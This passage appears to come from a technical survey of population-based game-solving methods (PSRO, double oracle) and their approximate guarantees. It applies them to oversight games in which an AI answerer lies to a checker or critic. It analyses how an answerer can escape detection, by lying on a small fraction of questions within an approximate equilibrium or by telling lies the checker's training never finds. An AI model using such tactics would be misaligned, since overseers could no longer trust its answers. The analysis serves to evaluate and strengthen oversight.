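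The bonus still lowered exploitability in a test game whose strategies are points on a plane with seven humps, from 0.82 without it to 0.03 with λ = 2 and 0.16 with λ = 50. In Goofspiel with eight cards, the method won 62% of its games on average against three other versions of PSRO. The best value of λ differs between games, and Yao and colleagues offer no rule for choosing it.

### Minimising exploitability over the population

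Anytime double oracle prevents this rise in exploitability by solving two restricted games in each round. In one, player 1 can use only its population while player 2 can use any strategy, and in the other the roles are reversed. Each player takes its mixture from the game in which it is restricted. In the three-strategy game above, this gives the safer mixture, with an exploitability of 4/3. Each mixture is the least exploitable one the population allows, so exploitability never rises and a developer can stop at any time.

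A linear program can solve these games when the full payoff table is small. Anytime PSRO approximates the solution by training an opponent to beat the current mixture while shifting the mixture's weight towards the policies that do best against that opponent. The approximation loses the guarantee, because an undertrained opponent makes a weak mixture look safe. In Leduc poker with deep reinforcement learning, the method performed about as well as PSRO but fluctuated much less.

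Bighashdel and colleagues report an objection to the reasoning behind the method. No rule for adding strategies ever raises population exploitability. This is a good reason to play the least exploitable mixture once training ends, but not in itself a reason to train new policies against that mixture.

Training against the opponent's least exploitable mixture can fail in the game between the answerer and the checker. The answerer's strategy set includes honesty from the start, so its least exploitable mixture is always pure honesty. The checker therefore trains only against an honest answerer, and every check does equally well. If the oracle keeps returning check a, the checker never learns to look for lies B and D, and exploitability stays at 1. Ordinary double oracle avoids this because its answerer tells both lies during training.

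To avoid this problem, McAleer and colleagues require each best response to be new. In this game, the requirement would add checks b and d. But they note that new best responses could be hard to find in large games. If a critic faced an honest debater and had 10^4,699 equally good critiques, an arbitrary new one would rarely prepare the critic for a lie.

### Adding a mixed policy

The methods so far mostly add deterministic policies, and an equilibrium may need many of them. Suppose seven strategies form a ring in which each beats the one before it, loses to the one after it and ties with the rest. The only equilibrium plays all seven equally often. A method that adds pure strategies must find all seven, but a single policy that randomises equally among them would be enough. *Self-Play PSRO* (McAleer, Wang and colleagues, 2022) makes this argument with a ring of six. That example doesn't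 quite work, because playing every second strategy equally often is already an equilibrium, but the argument holds for any odd number.

Self-play PSRO extends Anytime PSRO by training an additional policy for each player. While the opponent learns to beat the player's mixture, the additional policy learns to beat that opponent. The additional policy is also part of the mixture, so the opponent has to adapt to it. At the end of the round, the method adds the average of the policy's behaviour during training, along with an ordinary best response. The average is usually a mixed strategy because the policy responds to a changing opponent.

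The additional policy learns from games that the method plays anyway, so it needs more computation but no more games. In early rounds of Leduc poker, Liar's Dice and a small version of Battleship, exploitability fell much faster than with Anytime PSRO. However, nothing guarantees that the average is close to an equilibrium. A changing policy also makes it harder to find the right mixture, and exploitability tends to level off at a higher value. McAleer and colleagues switch back to Anytime PSRO after some rounds, but have no principled way to decide when.

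### The limits of known payoffs

*Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* gives a general argument for looking beyond the restricted game. By its theorem mentioned earlier, any rule that uses only payoffs among known strategies will, on some game, either add every strategy or never converge. Such a game exists for any starting strategy and any number N of strategies per player, even with exact best responses.

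The proof constructs a game one strategy at a time, based on how the rule turns the known payoffs into a mixture. Each new strategy is a best response to the current mixture, was not a best response to any earlier mixture, and beats every strategy so far. If an existing strategy already exploits the mixture well enough, the oracle returns that strategy instead, and if the rule keeps producing such mixtures, PSRO never adds a new strategy. Otherwise, PSRO adds every other strategy before it finds the last one, which beats all the others, so always playing it is the equilibrium.

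A companion theorem shows that a different rule can solve some of these games in fewer rounds. For any odd S, there is a game of this kind whose equilibrium uses S strategies, and the other rule finds that equilibrium within S + 2 rounds. With 100 strategies and S = 1, it needs at most three rounds instead of 99. But this rule is tailored to the game and uses its full payoff table, so the theorem doesn't give a practical way to choose strategies.

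### Global PSRO

Global PSRO looks for such routes by trying several additions and keeping the one that helps the population most. Each round has two phases.

In the exploration phase, the program forms 16 mixtures of known policies. One is the restricted equilibrium, and the other 15 are random. A single network takes a description of a mixture as input and learns a response to each one, which requires much less compute than training 16 networks.

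In the selection phase, the program temporarily adds each response to the population and uses Anytime PSRO's method to estimate the population exploitability. A second shared network acts as the attackers. The program keeps the response with the lowest estimate and the attacker trained against it, so each round adds two policies.

A weak attacker could make a useless candidate look good, so the program also tests each attacker against the old population's least exploitable mixture. Suppose the old estimate of that mixture's exploitability was 0.50, but the new attacker earns only 0.30 against it. The attacker is probably 0.20 too weak. If the candidate has a weight of 10% in the new mixture, the program adds 90% of this shortfall to the new exploitability estimate, raising it from 0.28 to 0.46. A candidate with little weight in the new mixture can't have improved the population much, so the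 program adds nearly the full shortfall.

The main comparison used Goofspiel with 13 cards. Every method had the same number of simulated game steps, and the steps Global PSRO used for selection counted toward its total. The table shows estimated population exploitability, averaged over four runs. NeuPL also represents its whole population with one network, and AlphaRank is a solver based on long-run evolutionary dynamics.

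| Method | After 19 million steps | After 154 million steps |
|---|---|---|
| PSRO, restricted equilibrium | 1.16 | 0.39 |
| PSRO, projected replicator dynamics | 1.33 | 0.73 |
| PSRO, uniform mixture | 1.00 | 0.46 |
| Policy-space diversity, restricted equilibrium | 1.34 | 0.42 |
| Policy-space diversity, uniform mixture | 1.11 | 0.30 |
| Anytime PSRO | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| NeuPL, AlphaRank | 0.49 | 0.26 |
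| Global PSRO | 0.61 | 0.09 |

Global PSRO finished with less than a quarter of PSRO's population exploitability, but its final figure is uncertain. The estimate rose from 0.11 to 0.17 between 77 and 96 million steps, and true population exploitability can't rise, so the estimates must be off by several hundredths. The diversity bonus helped when policies trained against a uniform mixture, but not when they trained against the restricted equilibrium.

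In smaller games, performance dropped most when the program considered only the response to the restricted equilibrium or chose among the 16 at random. Replacing the estimates with exact values helped only a little. In Kuhn poker, ordinary PSRO sometimes did slightly better, because its restricted game soon resembles the full one.

Global PSRO's theorems assume exact best responses, which also make its estimates of population exploitability exact. Under that assumption, it reaches an equilibrium whenever its base rule would, provided that the base rule's candidate is always among the options and wins ties. Ties can be common. In the answerer and checker game, no single addition to the starting populations lowers population exploitability, so the selection step would have no basis for preferring one candidate over another.

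Another theorem concerns a family of the games that defeat rules based on known payoffs. If the program tries K mixtures per round, the expected number of additions is at most

2 + 2S / (1 − (1 − c)^(K−1)),

or N − 1 if that is smaller. The constant c is a lower bound on the chance that a random mixture leads the oracle to a particular missing equilibrium strategy. For K = 16 and S = 1, the formula gives about 4.5 additions if c is 0.1, but about 133,000 if c is one in a million. The value of c depends on the game, and a developer who hasn't found the missing strategy has no obvious way to measure it.

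### Diversity and undiscovered lies

In an oversight game, a diversity bonus can steer the search away from an important lie. When the checker has only check a, lies B and D both earn 1. Once B is in the population, D adds nothing to payoff diversity, even though D later beats a checker with checks a and b. An exact oracle would still find D when it became the best response, but the bonus wouldn't help find it.

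Comparing behaviour has the opposite weakness. If a dishonest debater rewords an old argument, the token probabilities change, so the policy looks new even though a critic could answer it in the same way. A developer could compare topics or rhetorical tactics instead, but the search would then give no bonus to a deception that differed only in ways nobody had thought to measure.

Balduzzi and colleagues write that, without further assumptions about a game, a finite population can't support strong conclusions about the whole game. For example, someone who has seen only rock and paper would conclude that rock is worthless, and would be wrong once scissors appeared. They suggest training against random mixtures of opponents, which they expect to uncover everything eventually, but they don't say how long that would take.

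A thousand varied dishonest debaters would probably train a better critic than a thousand similar ones. But the developer couldn't tell from their variety how many winning lies were still missing. Population exploitability is a better measure because it is defined over every strategy in the full game. In a language game, though, the attacker a developer trains to estimate it may miss the same lies.

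## What the guarantee becomes when best responses are approximate

Double oracle's convergence proof needs exact best responses, but PSRO trains its responses. What remains of the guarantee depends on how good they are.

### Responses within ε of the best

Dinh, Yang and colleagues (2021) prove in *Online Double Oracle* that double oracle ends in an ε-equilibrium if each oracle always returns an ε-best response. An ε-best response is a strategy whose payoff in the full game is within ε of the highest possible.

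Let x and y be the restricted equilibrium, with payoff w to the first player, and suppose the first player's oracle returns a strategy r that is already in the population. Since x is optimal within the population, r earns at most w against y. Because r is also within ε of the best response to y, no strategy earns more than w + ε against y, and the first player can gain at most ε by switching. The same argument applies to the second player. Exploitability is the sum of the two gains, so it is at most 2ε. As with exact responses, the algorithm must stop because there are finitely many strategies. Assos and colleagues show that ε-best responses are also enough in some infinite games, where the final error is proportional to ε.

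Li, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Solve Asymmetric Combinatorial-Continuous Zero-Sum Games?*, allow a different error for each player. In one of their games, a defender picks a patrol route and an attacker sets the probability of attacking each target. Suppose the algorithm stops when the oracles report a gap of at most τ, and their responses are within ε₁ and ε₂ of the best. The first oracle's payoff is at most ε₁ below U, and the second's is at most ε₂ above L, so the true gap is at most τ + ε₁ + ε₂. If the reported gap is 0.03 and the errors are 0.05 and 0.02, exploitability is at most 0.10.

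Unlike an exact oracle, an approximate one can return a response that does worse than the player's current mixture. Li and colleagues' algorithm discards such a response, and the stopping test should then use the current payoff w in place of the discarded response's payoff. Otherwise, if one player's response lost 0.2 and the other's gained 0.2, the reported gap would be zero and the run would stop even though it had just found an improvement.

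The bound depends only on the searches in the last round, so a poor response in an earlier round may waste time but doesn't weaken the bound. Weak oracles can also shorten a run. With a tolerance of zero, exact double oracle may never stop in an infinite game, but Li and colleagues prove that their algorithm does stop if the oracles' errors don't shrink to zero. An early stop may therefore mean that the game was easy or that the oracle was weak.

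### Learning while the population grows

Dinh and colleagues use the same assumption in Online Double Oracle, which never solves the restricted game exactly. They wanted a player who could exploit weak opponents. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium mixture only breaks even against someone who always plays rock, while a player who learns from experience soon plays mostly paper. The standard measure of such learning is regret, the player's total loss minus that of the best single strategy in hindsight.

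In each round, the player uses a mixture over its population and sees how every known strategy would have done. It then multiplies each strategy's weight by e^(−μ × loss), where μ sets the learning speed. The oracle responds to the opponent's average play since the population last grew. If the response is new, the player adds it to the population, resets all weights to equal values and starts a new learning window.

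For losses between 0 and 1, the regret in a window of Tᵢ rounds with i strategies is at most √(Tᵢ ln i / 2). This bound normally covers only known strategies. But a window ends as soon as an unknown strategy would have done better, so it covers the full game too. A player who ends with k strategies has had k windows, and adding up their bounds gives a total regret of at most √(kT ln k / 2) after T rounds. The average regret is therefore at most

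√(k ln k / 2T).

When both players learn this way, the exploitability of their average strategies is at most the sum of their average regrets. If each player ends with 100 strategies, about 92,000 rounds are enough to bring exploitability down to 0.1.

With ε-best responses, the best known strategy may be worse than the best in the full game by up to ε per round. This adds ε to each player's average regret. More rounds of learning shrink the square-root term but not the ε.

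Dinh and colleagues expect k to be small because equilibria often use few strategies. In the 15 payoff tables they examined, with 56 to 1,933 strategies each, the equilibrium used between 1 and 27. The equilibrium for a table of 888 AlphaStar policies used only three. But a table of 1,470 Connect Four strategies covers a tiny part of that game, so its equilibrium may differ from the full game's. Dinh and colleagues acknowledge that k could equal the total number of strategies in the worst case and leave a better bound to future work.

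In their paper on Virtual Double Oracle, Wang and colleagues split full-game exploitability into two parts. The first is what players could gain by switching to strategies in the final populations. The second, which the paper calls the discovery gap, is the additional gain available from strategies outside those populations. Learning reduces the first part, but only a search that finds the missing strategies can reduce the discovery gap.

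Wang and colleagues also weakened the oracle on purpose, in card games small enough to compute exploitability exactly. One weak oracle found the best response and then replaced its move with a random one in 10% of situations. The other responded perfectly, but to a sample of ten opposing strategies instead of the whole mixture. In Leduc poker with an exact oracle, their method of weighting new strategies by past results beat resetting the weights, but with either weak oracle it did worse. They suggest that the method relies too heavily on early, noisy responses. A comparison of meta-strategy solvers that uses exact responses may therefore favour the wrong one for PSRO.

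### Who certifies ε

Certifying ε requires an upper bound on what any strategy in the full game can earn. The robot's shortest-path algorithm provides one because it proves that no route is better than the one it finds. In the checkpoint problem, an integer programming solver keeps an upper bound on the best payoff as it works, so a search that stops early can still give a valid ε.

Reinforcement learning produces a policy and an estimate of its payoff, but no upper bound on what other policies could earn. The only bound that always holds is the highest payoff in the game, which is 1 for the answerer in the earlier example. If a trained response earns 0, we know only that it is within 1 of the best, so there could still be an undetected lie that always works. *Game-Theoretic Co-Evolution for LLM-Based Heuristic Discovery* describes the oracle's role in PSRO as returning a high-performing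 strategy, not a provably optimal one.

Li and colleagues assume values of ε₁ and ε₂ in their theorem that their experiments don't measure. They trained both players with reinforcement learning on two routing problems and a patrolling game. With 20 locations, the reported exploitability fell to 0.05, 0.10 and 0.03. They calculated these figures from the responses their own training found, so by their theorem the true exploitability could be higher by ε₁ + ε₂. Bighashdel and colleagues, in their work on joint experience, note that exact calculation is possible only in small discrete games.

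The word "best" can mean even less when a language model supplies the responses. *A Game-Theoretic Negotiation Framework for Cross-Cultural Consensus in LLMs* (2025) applies PSRO to debates in which the strategies are written guidelines. It avoids reinforcement learning because of the cost and because random sampling often gets stuck on poor guidelines. Instead, its program analyses the opponent's strategy and generates guidelines that attack its weaknesses, cover its gaps or introduce new perspectives. The highest-scoring guideline becomes the "best response". This could be a sensible way to search, but the result is only the best of the candidates generated.

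### Equilibrium for players with limited search

Without a value for ε, we can still define an equilibrium by what the players are able to find, as *Beyond Local Nash Equilibria for Adversarial Networks* (Oliehoek, Savani and colleagues, 2018) does. The paper is about generative adversarial networks, in which a generator produces fake data and a classifier tries to tell it from real data. Ordinary training changes both networks in small steps, so at best it reaches a local equilibrium, where no small change helps either player but a very different network might do much better.

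Mixed strategies remove this kind of trap. Computers store network parameters with limited precision, so a network of fixed size has finitely many possible settings and the game is finite. If some distant network r would gain g against the opponent's mixture, a player can give r a small probability δ and gain δg immediately, without passing through the worse networks in between. Any local equilibrium in the space of mixtures is therefore a global one, but r is still hard to find among an enormous number of networks.

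Oliehoek and colleagues describe the limits of this search with three definitions:

- A player's computable set contains the strategies that it can find as responses with its available resources.
- A resource-bounded best response is a strategy that earns the most among those in the computable set.
- A resource-bounded equilibrium is a pair of mixed strategies where neither player gains by using its search once more and switching to the result.

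Their algorithm, a version of Parallel Nash Memory, works like double oracle with resource-bounded best responses. It stops when the two players' gains from the new responses add up to zero or less. Every strategy in a player's population came from an earlier search, so it belongs to that player's computable set. The new response is the best in that set, so it does at least as well as the current mixture, and neither player's gain can be negative. If the gains add up to at most zero, both must be zero, and the pair of mixtures is a resource-bounded equilibrium. The algorithm must stop because each computable set is finite and it never discards a strategy. If the searches always return ε-best responses, the result is also an ε-equilibrium.

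The proof requires a consistent search, meaning that if training can find a strategy against one opponent, it must find that strategy or a better one whenever that strategy is the best computable response. Real training doesn't guarantee this, but we can compare each new response with the policies already in the population and keep whichever does best. Passing the stopping test then means that neither player's search found an improvement.

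A search with a random starting point can fail on one attempt and succeed on the next. Oliehoek and colleagues define the computable set for such searches as everything the search might return, but still allow each player only one attempt, so whether a pair of strategies passes can depend on luck. In their experiments, they ran a fixed number of rounds instead of stopping after a failed search.

They call the algorithm's progress monotonic, and explain in a footnote that this roughly means each player becomes secure against more of the opponent's strategies. The worst case doesn't necessarily keep improving. They acknowledge in the same footnote that part of the game may always remain unseen, and that discovering it later may reveal a very poor worst-case payoff for one of the players.

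The definition also requires a fixed amount of computation. *On the Non-Existence of Nash Equilibrium in Games with Resource-Bounded Players* (2015) considers players who may use any amount of computation that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. In one of its games, a player sees an encrypted message and tries to guess the original. A few more guesses would always raise the chance of success, so no best response exists. Similarly, a pair of debaters may be in equilibrium when the search is limited to one million episodes but not when it is limited to two million. The survey by Bighashdel and colleagues describes a resource-bounded equilibrium as meaning "with these resources, we did not refute that this is an NE".

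### What happens when a search misses one strategy

The game between the answerer and the checker shows how much can go wrong when best responses are approximate. The answerer gains 1 for an undetected lie and loses 3 for a detected one, and checks a, b and d each catch only the matching lie. Suppose the answerer's search can't find lie D, while the checker's search is still exact.

| Round | Restricted equilibrium | L | Reported U | True U | Added |
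|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | honest against a | 0 | 1 | 1 | lie B |
| 2 | B against a | −3 | 1 | 1 | check b |
| 3 | honest against a and b, half each | 0 | 0 | 1 | nothing |

The first two rounds are the same as before. In round 3, lies A and B each earn −1 on average, and honesty earns 0. The search returns honesty, which is already in the population, and the run stops with a reported gap of 0. The true gap is 1, because D would escape both checks.

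The answerer is honest and only the checker is at fault, as in round 3 of the earlier run, but this time no later round corrects the checker. The uncorrected fault matters if someone reuses the checker to train a model that can find D.

Now suppose that the answerer's search is exact, but the checker's search can't find check d. The answerer adds D in round 3 and uses it all the time in round 4. Checks a and b both fail, so the checker's search finds no improvement. The run stops with a reported gap of 0 and an answerer who always lies. This table compares the possible outcomes:

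| Search | Final answerer | Final checker | Reported gap | True gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both exact | honest | a, b and d, a third each | 0 | 0 |
| Answerer can't find D | honest | a and b, half each | 0 | 1 |
| Checker can't find d | always tells lie D | a and b, half each | 0 | 4 |
| Answerer can't find D, checker can't find d | honest | a and b, half each | 0 | 1 |

All four outcomes are resource-bounded equilibria. In the third, the answerer wins 1 on every question, although the value of the full game is 0. Check d would reduce the answerer's payoff to −3, so the true gap is 4.

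Giving only one player more computation need not improve the solution, although Oliehoek and colleagues present it as an advantage of their method that more computation can find better ones. In the last row, neither player can find its missing strategy and the answerer is honest. If we improve only the answerer's search, we move to the third row, where it always lies and exploitability is four times as high. In this game, training produces an honest answerer only if the checker can find a check for every lie the answerer can find. This resembles Irving and colleagues' central claim that refuting a lie is easier than telling one, but here it has to hold for what training can find, not just for what is possible in principle.

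### Improvements that a search rarely finds

A search that sometimes misses D is less of a problem in theory. Bighashdel and colleagues write that PSRO with a Nash solver still converges in finite games, given enough rounds, if it always has a non-zero probability of finding a beneficial deviation. If that probability is at least p per search, the average wait for an improvement is at most 1/p searches. But the program has to keep searching after a failure, and the statement includes no bound on the number of rounds needed.

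Suppose each independent training run has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding D. The probability that n runs all miss it is 0.999ⁿ. For 100 runs this is 0.90, so a developer who stops after 100 failures would miss D nine times out of ten. Reducing the probability to 0.05 takes about 3,000 runs. If each run used 250,000 episodes, the most that Lanctot and colleagues used per round in their poker experiments, the total would be about 750 million episodes.

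Failed searches are therefore weak evidence against something that is hard to find. If we start out 50% confident that a lie like D exists, 100 failed searches lower that only to about 47%, and 3,000 lower it to about 5%. We need roughly 3/p searches to have a 95% chance of finding something that each search finds with probability p. For a lie that training would find once in 10^30 attempts, that is 3 × 10^30 searches.

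These calculations also assume that the searches are independent. Runs that start from the same pretrained model, use the same prompts and explore in the same way may all miss the same lie, so a hundred of them could provide little more evidence than one. If the model avoids a strategy during training, for example, the probability of finding it may be zero, however many searches we run. We also can't infer from failed searches how much the missing strategy would gain, since a lie that is hard to find may work every time.

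### Noise in the payoff table

PSRO also has to estimate the payoffs among the strategies it knows. Suppose each player has 50 policies, payoffs lie between −1 and 1, and every pair plays 1,000 episodes. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of independent results is likely to be from its expected value. For n episodes with payoffs in this range, the probability of an error of δ or more is at most

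2e^(−nδ²/2).

The table has 2,500 entries, so the chance that at least one of them has an error this large is at most 2,500 times as high. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for δ gives

δ = √(2 ln 100,000 / n),

or about 0.15 for n = 1,000. We can then be 95% confident that every entry is within 0.15 of its true value. For a single entry, the error would be about 0.09.

*CAP-DO* shows that payoff errors of δ can change the gap by 2δ, or 0.30 here. Similarly, Li and colleagues prove that if a pair of strategies is an ε-equilibrium under the estimated payoffs, it is an (ε + 2δ)-equilibrium under the true ones. The actual error will usually be smaller, because a mixture averages over many entries. But the solver chooses the mixture from the noisy table, so it tends to favour policies that were lucky in their test games. A similar bias arises if a program picks the best of several new policies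 and reports the score that it used for the selection. The program should test the chosen policy again on new episodes.

The error grows slowly with the size of the table. Going from 50 to 500 policies per player multiplies the number of entries by 100 but raises δ only from 0.15 to 0.18. But reducing δ to 0.01 for the 50-by-50 table takes about 230,000 episodes per entry, or 576 million in total.

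If these estimates also cover the new responses, we can combine the two kinds of error:

true gap ≤ reported gap + 2δ + ε₁ + ε₂.

A developer can make 2δ as small as the budget allows by running more episodes between known policies, but this does not reduce ε₁ or ε₂. Without upper bounds on ε₁ and ε₂, we have no upper bound on the true gap.

### Rare lies

Even a small, certified ε leaves room for some dishonesty, because payoffs are averages over many questions. Suppose an answerer lies on a fraction f of questions, gaining g each time, and is honest on the rest. Its average payoff rises by fg. An ε-equilibrium allows either player a possible gain of up to ε, so it doesn't rule out this strategy if fg ≤ ε.

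With ε = 0.01 and g = 1, the answerer could profit by lying on one question in 100. A model that answers ten million questions a day could tell 100,000 successful lies a day. If a win in a debate counts as 1 and a loss as −1, turning a certain loss into a win gains 2. An error of 0.30 in the gap, as in the previous example, could then hide such lies on 15% of questions.

An approximate equilibrium can even contain lies that leave the answerer worse off than honesty would. Suppose the checker uses a, b and d equally, and the answerer tells lie D on one question in 300. The answerer would do slightly better by being honest. The checker could lower the answerer's payoff to −0.01 by always using d, so exploitability is exactly 0.01. A run with a tolerance of 0.01 would accept this pair of strategies, even with exact oracles and exact payoffs.

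Testing on a random sample of questions may not reveal the problem. If a model lies on one question in 10,000, the chance that 1,000 test questions include such a lie is less than 10%. The reward also doesn't reflect how much harm a lie does. In our example, the answerer gets 1 for any lie the check misses, whether it misstates a date or hides a security flaw in a program.

A developer could divide the questions into categories and require a small gap in each. A lie that the model tells only on one topic in 1,000 barely changes the overall average but greatly changes the average for that topic. Reaching the same precision in every category would take about 1,000 times as many episodes, and the division would help only if the categories matched the situations in which the model lies. Kim and Lee's soundness condition avoids averaging because it covers every wrong solution to every problem,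 but confirming that a trained verifier meets it would require an exact search over all those solutions.

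## Estimating exploitability with trained attackers

A developer can't calculate the exploitability of a finished PSRO run, but can test the result by freezing one player's final mixture, training a new opponent against it, and recording how much that opponent gains. The developer then repeats the test with the roles reversed.

### Why the result is a lower bound

Let x and y be the frozen mixtures and u the first player's payoff. One attacker learns a strategy a to use against y, and another learns a strategy b to use against x. The estimate of exploitability is

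u(a, y) − u(x, b).

True exploitability has the same form, with exact best responses in place of a and b. Since a can't get a higher payoff against y than a best response would, and b can't hold x to a lower payoff than a best response would, the estimate can't be higher than true exploitability.

In the game between the answerer and the checker, if the answerer is honest and the checker uses checks a and b half the time each, true exploitability is 1. If the answerer's attacker finds lie D, the estimate is also 1. If it never finds anything better than honesty, the estimate is 0. If it settles on lie A, it earns −1, and the estimate is −1. True exploitability is never negative, so a negative estimate means an attacker did worse than the player it was meant to replace.

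A successful attack proves that the frozen player has a weakness, and anyone can replay it, but a failed attack shows only that one search with one budget found nothing. Knowing that the population contains an equilibrium doesn't show that the player is hard to exploit, because the final mixture may give the equilibrium strategies the wrong weights. Wang and colleagues point out in *Virtual Double Oracle* that a guarantee has to apply to the mixture the algorithm returns.

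For the bound to hold, the attacker may know the frozen strategy but not the opponent's hidden cards or which policy the program has drawn from the mixture. If it knew those, it could win more than any legitimate best response. The measured gain is also an average over a limited number of games, so it has the same kind of sampling error as the payoff table.

### Learned attackers in poker, chess and Go

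*Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) turned this test into a general method. Its attacker combines a neural network with tree search, as the game-playing program AlphaZero does. At each decision, the attacker uses the frozen player's policy to work out how likely each hidden hand is, samples hands in those proportions, and simulates how the game might continue. The network learns from these searches which moves to try first and who is likely to win.

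They first tested the attacker in games small enough to check. In Leduc poker and Liar's Dice, it found between 86% and 97% of the true exploitability of two weak policies. They then used a version of heads-up Texas hold'em with about 4.4 × 10^13 situations, and chose opponents simple enough that their exact exploitability could be calculated. The table compares the attacker with local best response, an older method designed for poker, in big blinds per game.

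| Frozen player | Learned attacker | Local best response | True exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always folds | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Always calls | 1.61 | 2.31 | 2.33 |
| Plays at random | 8.71 | 5.69 | 8.80 |

Local best response assumes that the opponent will keep calling, which makes it ideal against a player who does. It looks only a short way ahead, so it misses about a third of what it could win from a random player. The learned attacker does well against the random player but poorly against the one who keeps calling. Either method alone would badly underestimate one player's exploitability, but the higher of the two estimates is within about 1% of the true value in every row.

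Playing a policy against a strong opponent is a poor way to estimate its exploitability compared with training an attacker against it. In Leduc poker, Timbers and colleagues matched a near-equilibrium strategy against a policy that was more exploitable than random play. The near-equilibrium strategy won only 30% of what a best response would have won, because an equilibrium strategy limits its player's worst-case losses and isn't tailored to the opponent's mistakes.

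The chess results show that a failed attack can be misleading. The attacker learned to beat a version of AlphaZero that had trained for 50,000 batches of data, but not versions that had trained for 100,000 or more. Timbers and colleagues think the attacker never won a game against the later versions and so had nothing to learn from, which is why they don't conclude that those versions were safe. As one remedy, they suggest starting the attacker from a network that has already learned to predict the frozen program's games against itself.

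In Go, the attacker learned to win however much the frozen program searched, although learning took longer when the program searched more. The frozen program was strong enough to win every test game against two established Go programs. The attacker beat it by playing on until the board was almost full. The program then passed when it evaluated the position as a win, and lost under the scoring rules. Human players would have removed the dead stones and given the program the win. The attack was valid under the training rules, but it exploited a difference between those rules and the game people meant the program to play. Other researchers later trained attackers that beat superhuman Go programs.

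These attacks took a lot of computation. The chess and Go experiments used 68 of Google's TPU chips for a day. Even in Leduc poker, the learned attack took 150 seconds, while an exact best response took 30 millionths of a second.

### Attacks on adversarial networks

Oliehoek and colleagues used trained attackers to compare their population method with ordinary training of generative adversarial networks. In the main test, the real data were points in nine randomly placed clusters.

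They attacked both players, training a new generator to fool the frozen classifier and a new classifier to catch the frozen generator. Testing only the generator would have let them compare generators, but not judge how close a generator-classifier pair was to equilibrium.

In the first experiment, the attacking networks were fixed at 453 parameters in total. Solutions from the population method became less exploitable as it ran for more rounds and the mixtures grew. Making the ordinary networks larger didn't reliably help, and large ones remained very exploitable. The same was true of MGAN, which trains several generators together.

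The second experiment kept the solutions fixed and varied the attackers' size. Even small attackers could exploit the ordinary network. The MGAN solution had roughly the same moderate exploitability across several attacker sizes. The exploitability of the population's solution stayed near zero even against the largest attackers, although it had only 1,463 parameters, compared with 7,653 for the ordinary network.

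This is good evidence that the population method removed weaknesses that ordinary training had left behind. It is weaker evidence that the method's solution was close to a true equilibrium, because a larger network can represent more attacks but its training may still fail to find them. The estimates can also fall below zero, and Oliehoek and colleagues say their measure isn't a true distance to equilibrium.

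### Population methods and plain policy gradients

Trained attackers can also make comparisons between training methods misleading, because an attacker may be better at finding one method's mistakes than another's. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) avoided this by computing exact exploitability in larger games than most earlier work had used. The games were Liar's Dice with two five-sided dice per player, and versions of tic-tac-toe and three-by-three Hex in which players can't see their opponent's moves. Each game has between 6 and 27 million situations that a player can tell apart, compared with 936 in Leduc poker. The paper's program takes roughly 30 to 90 seconds to find exact best responses.

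They wanted to know whether PSRO and similar methods justified their added complexity over self-play with a policy gradient method, which adjusts a network directly to make successful moves more likely. They tested three policy gradient methods, including proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. All three raise the expected payoff with each update, limit how far the policy can move, and add a bonus for keeping the policy partly random. Without such a bonus, self-play tends to cycle.

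The study compared seven algorithms on five games. For each of the 35 combinations, Rudolph and colleagues tried 50 settings with three random seeds, for 5,250 runs in total. They then reran the best five settings for each combination with ten new seeds, which added 1,750 runs. Every run lasted 10 million steps, and the whole study took more than 345,000 CPU hours.

The three policy gradient methods performed about equally well, and none of the more specialised methods outperformed them. PSRO did poorly in three of the games. In Dark Hex, some PSRO runs found an exact equilibrium, while others with the same settings didn't. The table shows PSRO's exploitability across 50 settings, with the paper's figures doubled to give the sum over both players. The maximum is 2, reached when a best response wins every game in either seat. In the "abrupt" versions, a player who tries an occupied cell loses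 the turn.

| Game | Best tenth of settings | Median | Best tenth, longer oracle training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark Hex | 1.45 or less | 2.00 | 1.94 or less |
| Abrupt Dark Hex | 1.50 or less | 2.00 | 1.86 or less |
| Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 1.57 or less | 1.99 | 1.77 or less |
| Abrupt Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 1.59 or less | 1.98 | 1.87 or less |

For comparison, one of the policy gradient methods had an exploitability of about 0.28 in Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe and 0.40 in Abrupt Dark Hex, as measured by a trained attacker. Both figures are lower bounds, but the difference is large.

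The results got worse in the last column, where each oracle trained for up to 160,000 episodes instead of 8,000, probably because longer training leaves time for fewer rounds if the total number of steps is fixed. Slow progress from round to round can be a problem even with perfect oracles. After 512 rounds in three of the board games, fictitious play with exact best responses was still between 190 and 800 times as exploitable as a version of counterfactual regret minimisation.

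The study also suggests why earlier papers had found policy gradients weak. The bonus for randomness worked best with a weight between 0.05 and 0.2, but the default in popular software is between 0 and 0.01. Researchers who used the defaults would have been comparing their own methods with badly tuned policy gradients.

Rudolph and colleagues say they haven't established that policy gradients are better in general. Four of their five games are similar, and they tested only the original PSRO, not its many later variants. All the algorithms still seemed to be improving after 10 million steps. Their PSRO oracle also used deep Q-learning, an older algorithm that learns the value of each move, so PSRO might have done better with PPO as its oracle.

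Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested that possibility in *NashPG* by giving PSRO a PPO oracle. PSRO was still often slower than their own policy gradient method and sometimes ended with higher exploitability. Their comparison included exact results for two of Rudolph and colleagues' games. Their method also beat PSRO in matches of Liar's Dice, Texas hold'em and Battleship.

The results were different when PSRO had exact oracles. *How Much Due Diligence Before You Bid?* (Naboulsi, 2026) compared nine algorithms on small auction games about company takeovers. In one auction, PSRO with exact best responses reached an exploitability of 0.010 in 44 seconds, while the two best policy gradient methods reached 0.026 and 0.032 in about 300 seconds. This suggests that much of PSRO's trouble in the larger games comes from the compute needed to train responses and the quality of those responses. But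 each bidder in these auctions makes only one decision, and exact oracles aren't available when the game is too large to enumerate.

Newer PSRO variants might also close the gap. The tests in *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* don't settle this, because they use a different set of games. Their version of Liar's Dice has one three-sided die per player. Policy gradient methods are improving too. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a variant with over 15% lower exploitability than earlier policy gradient methods on three of the same games.

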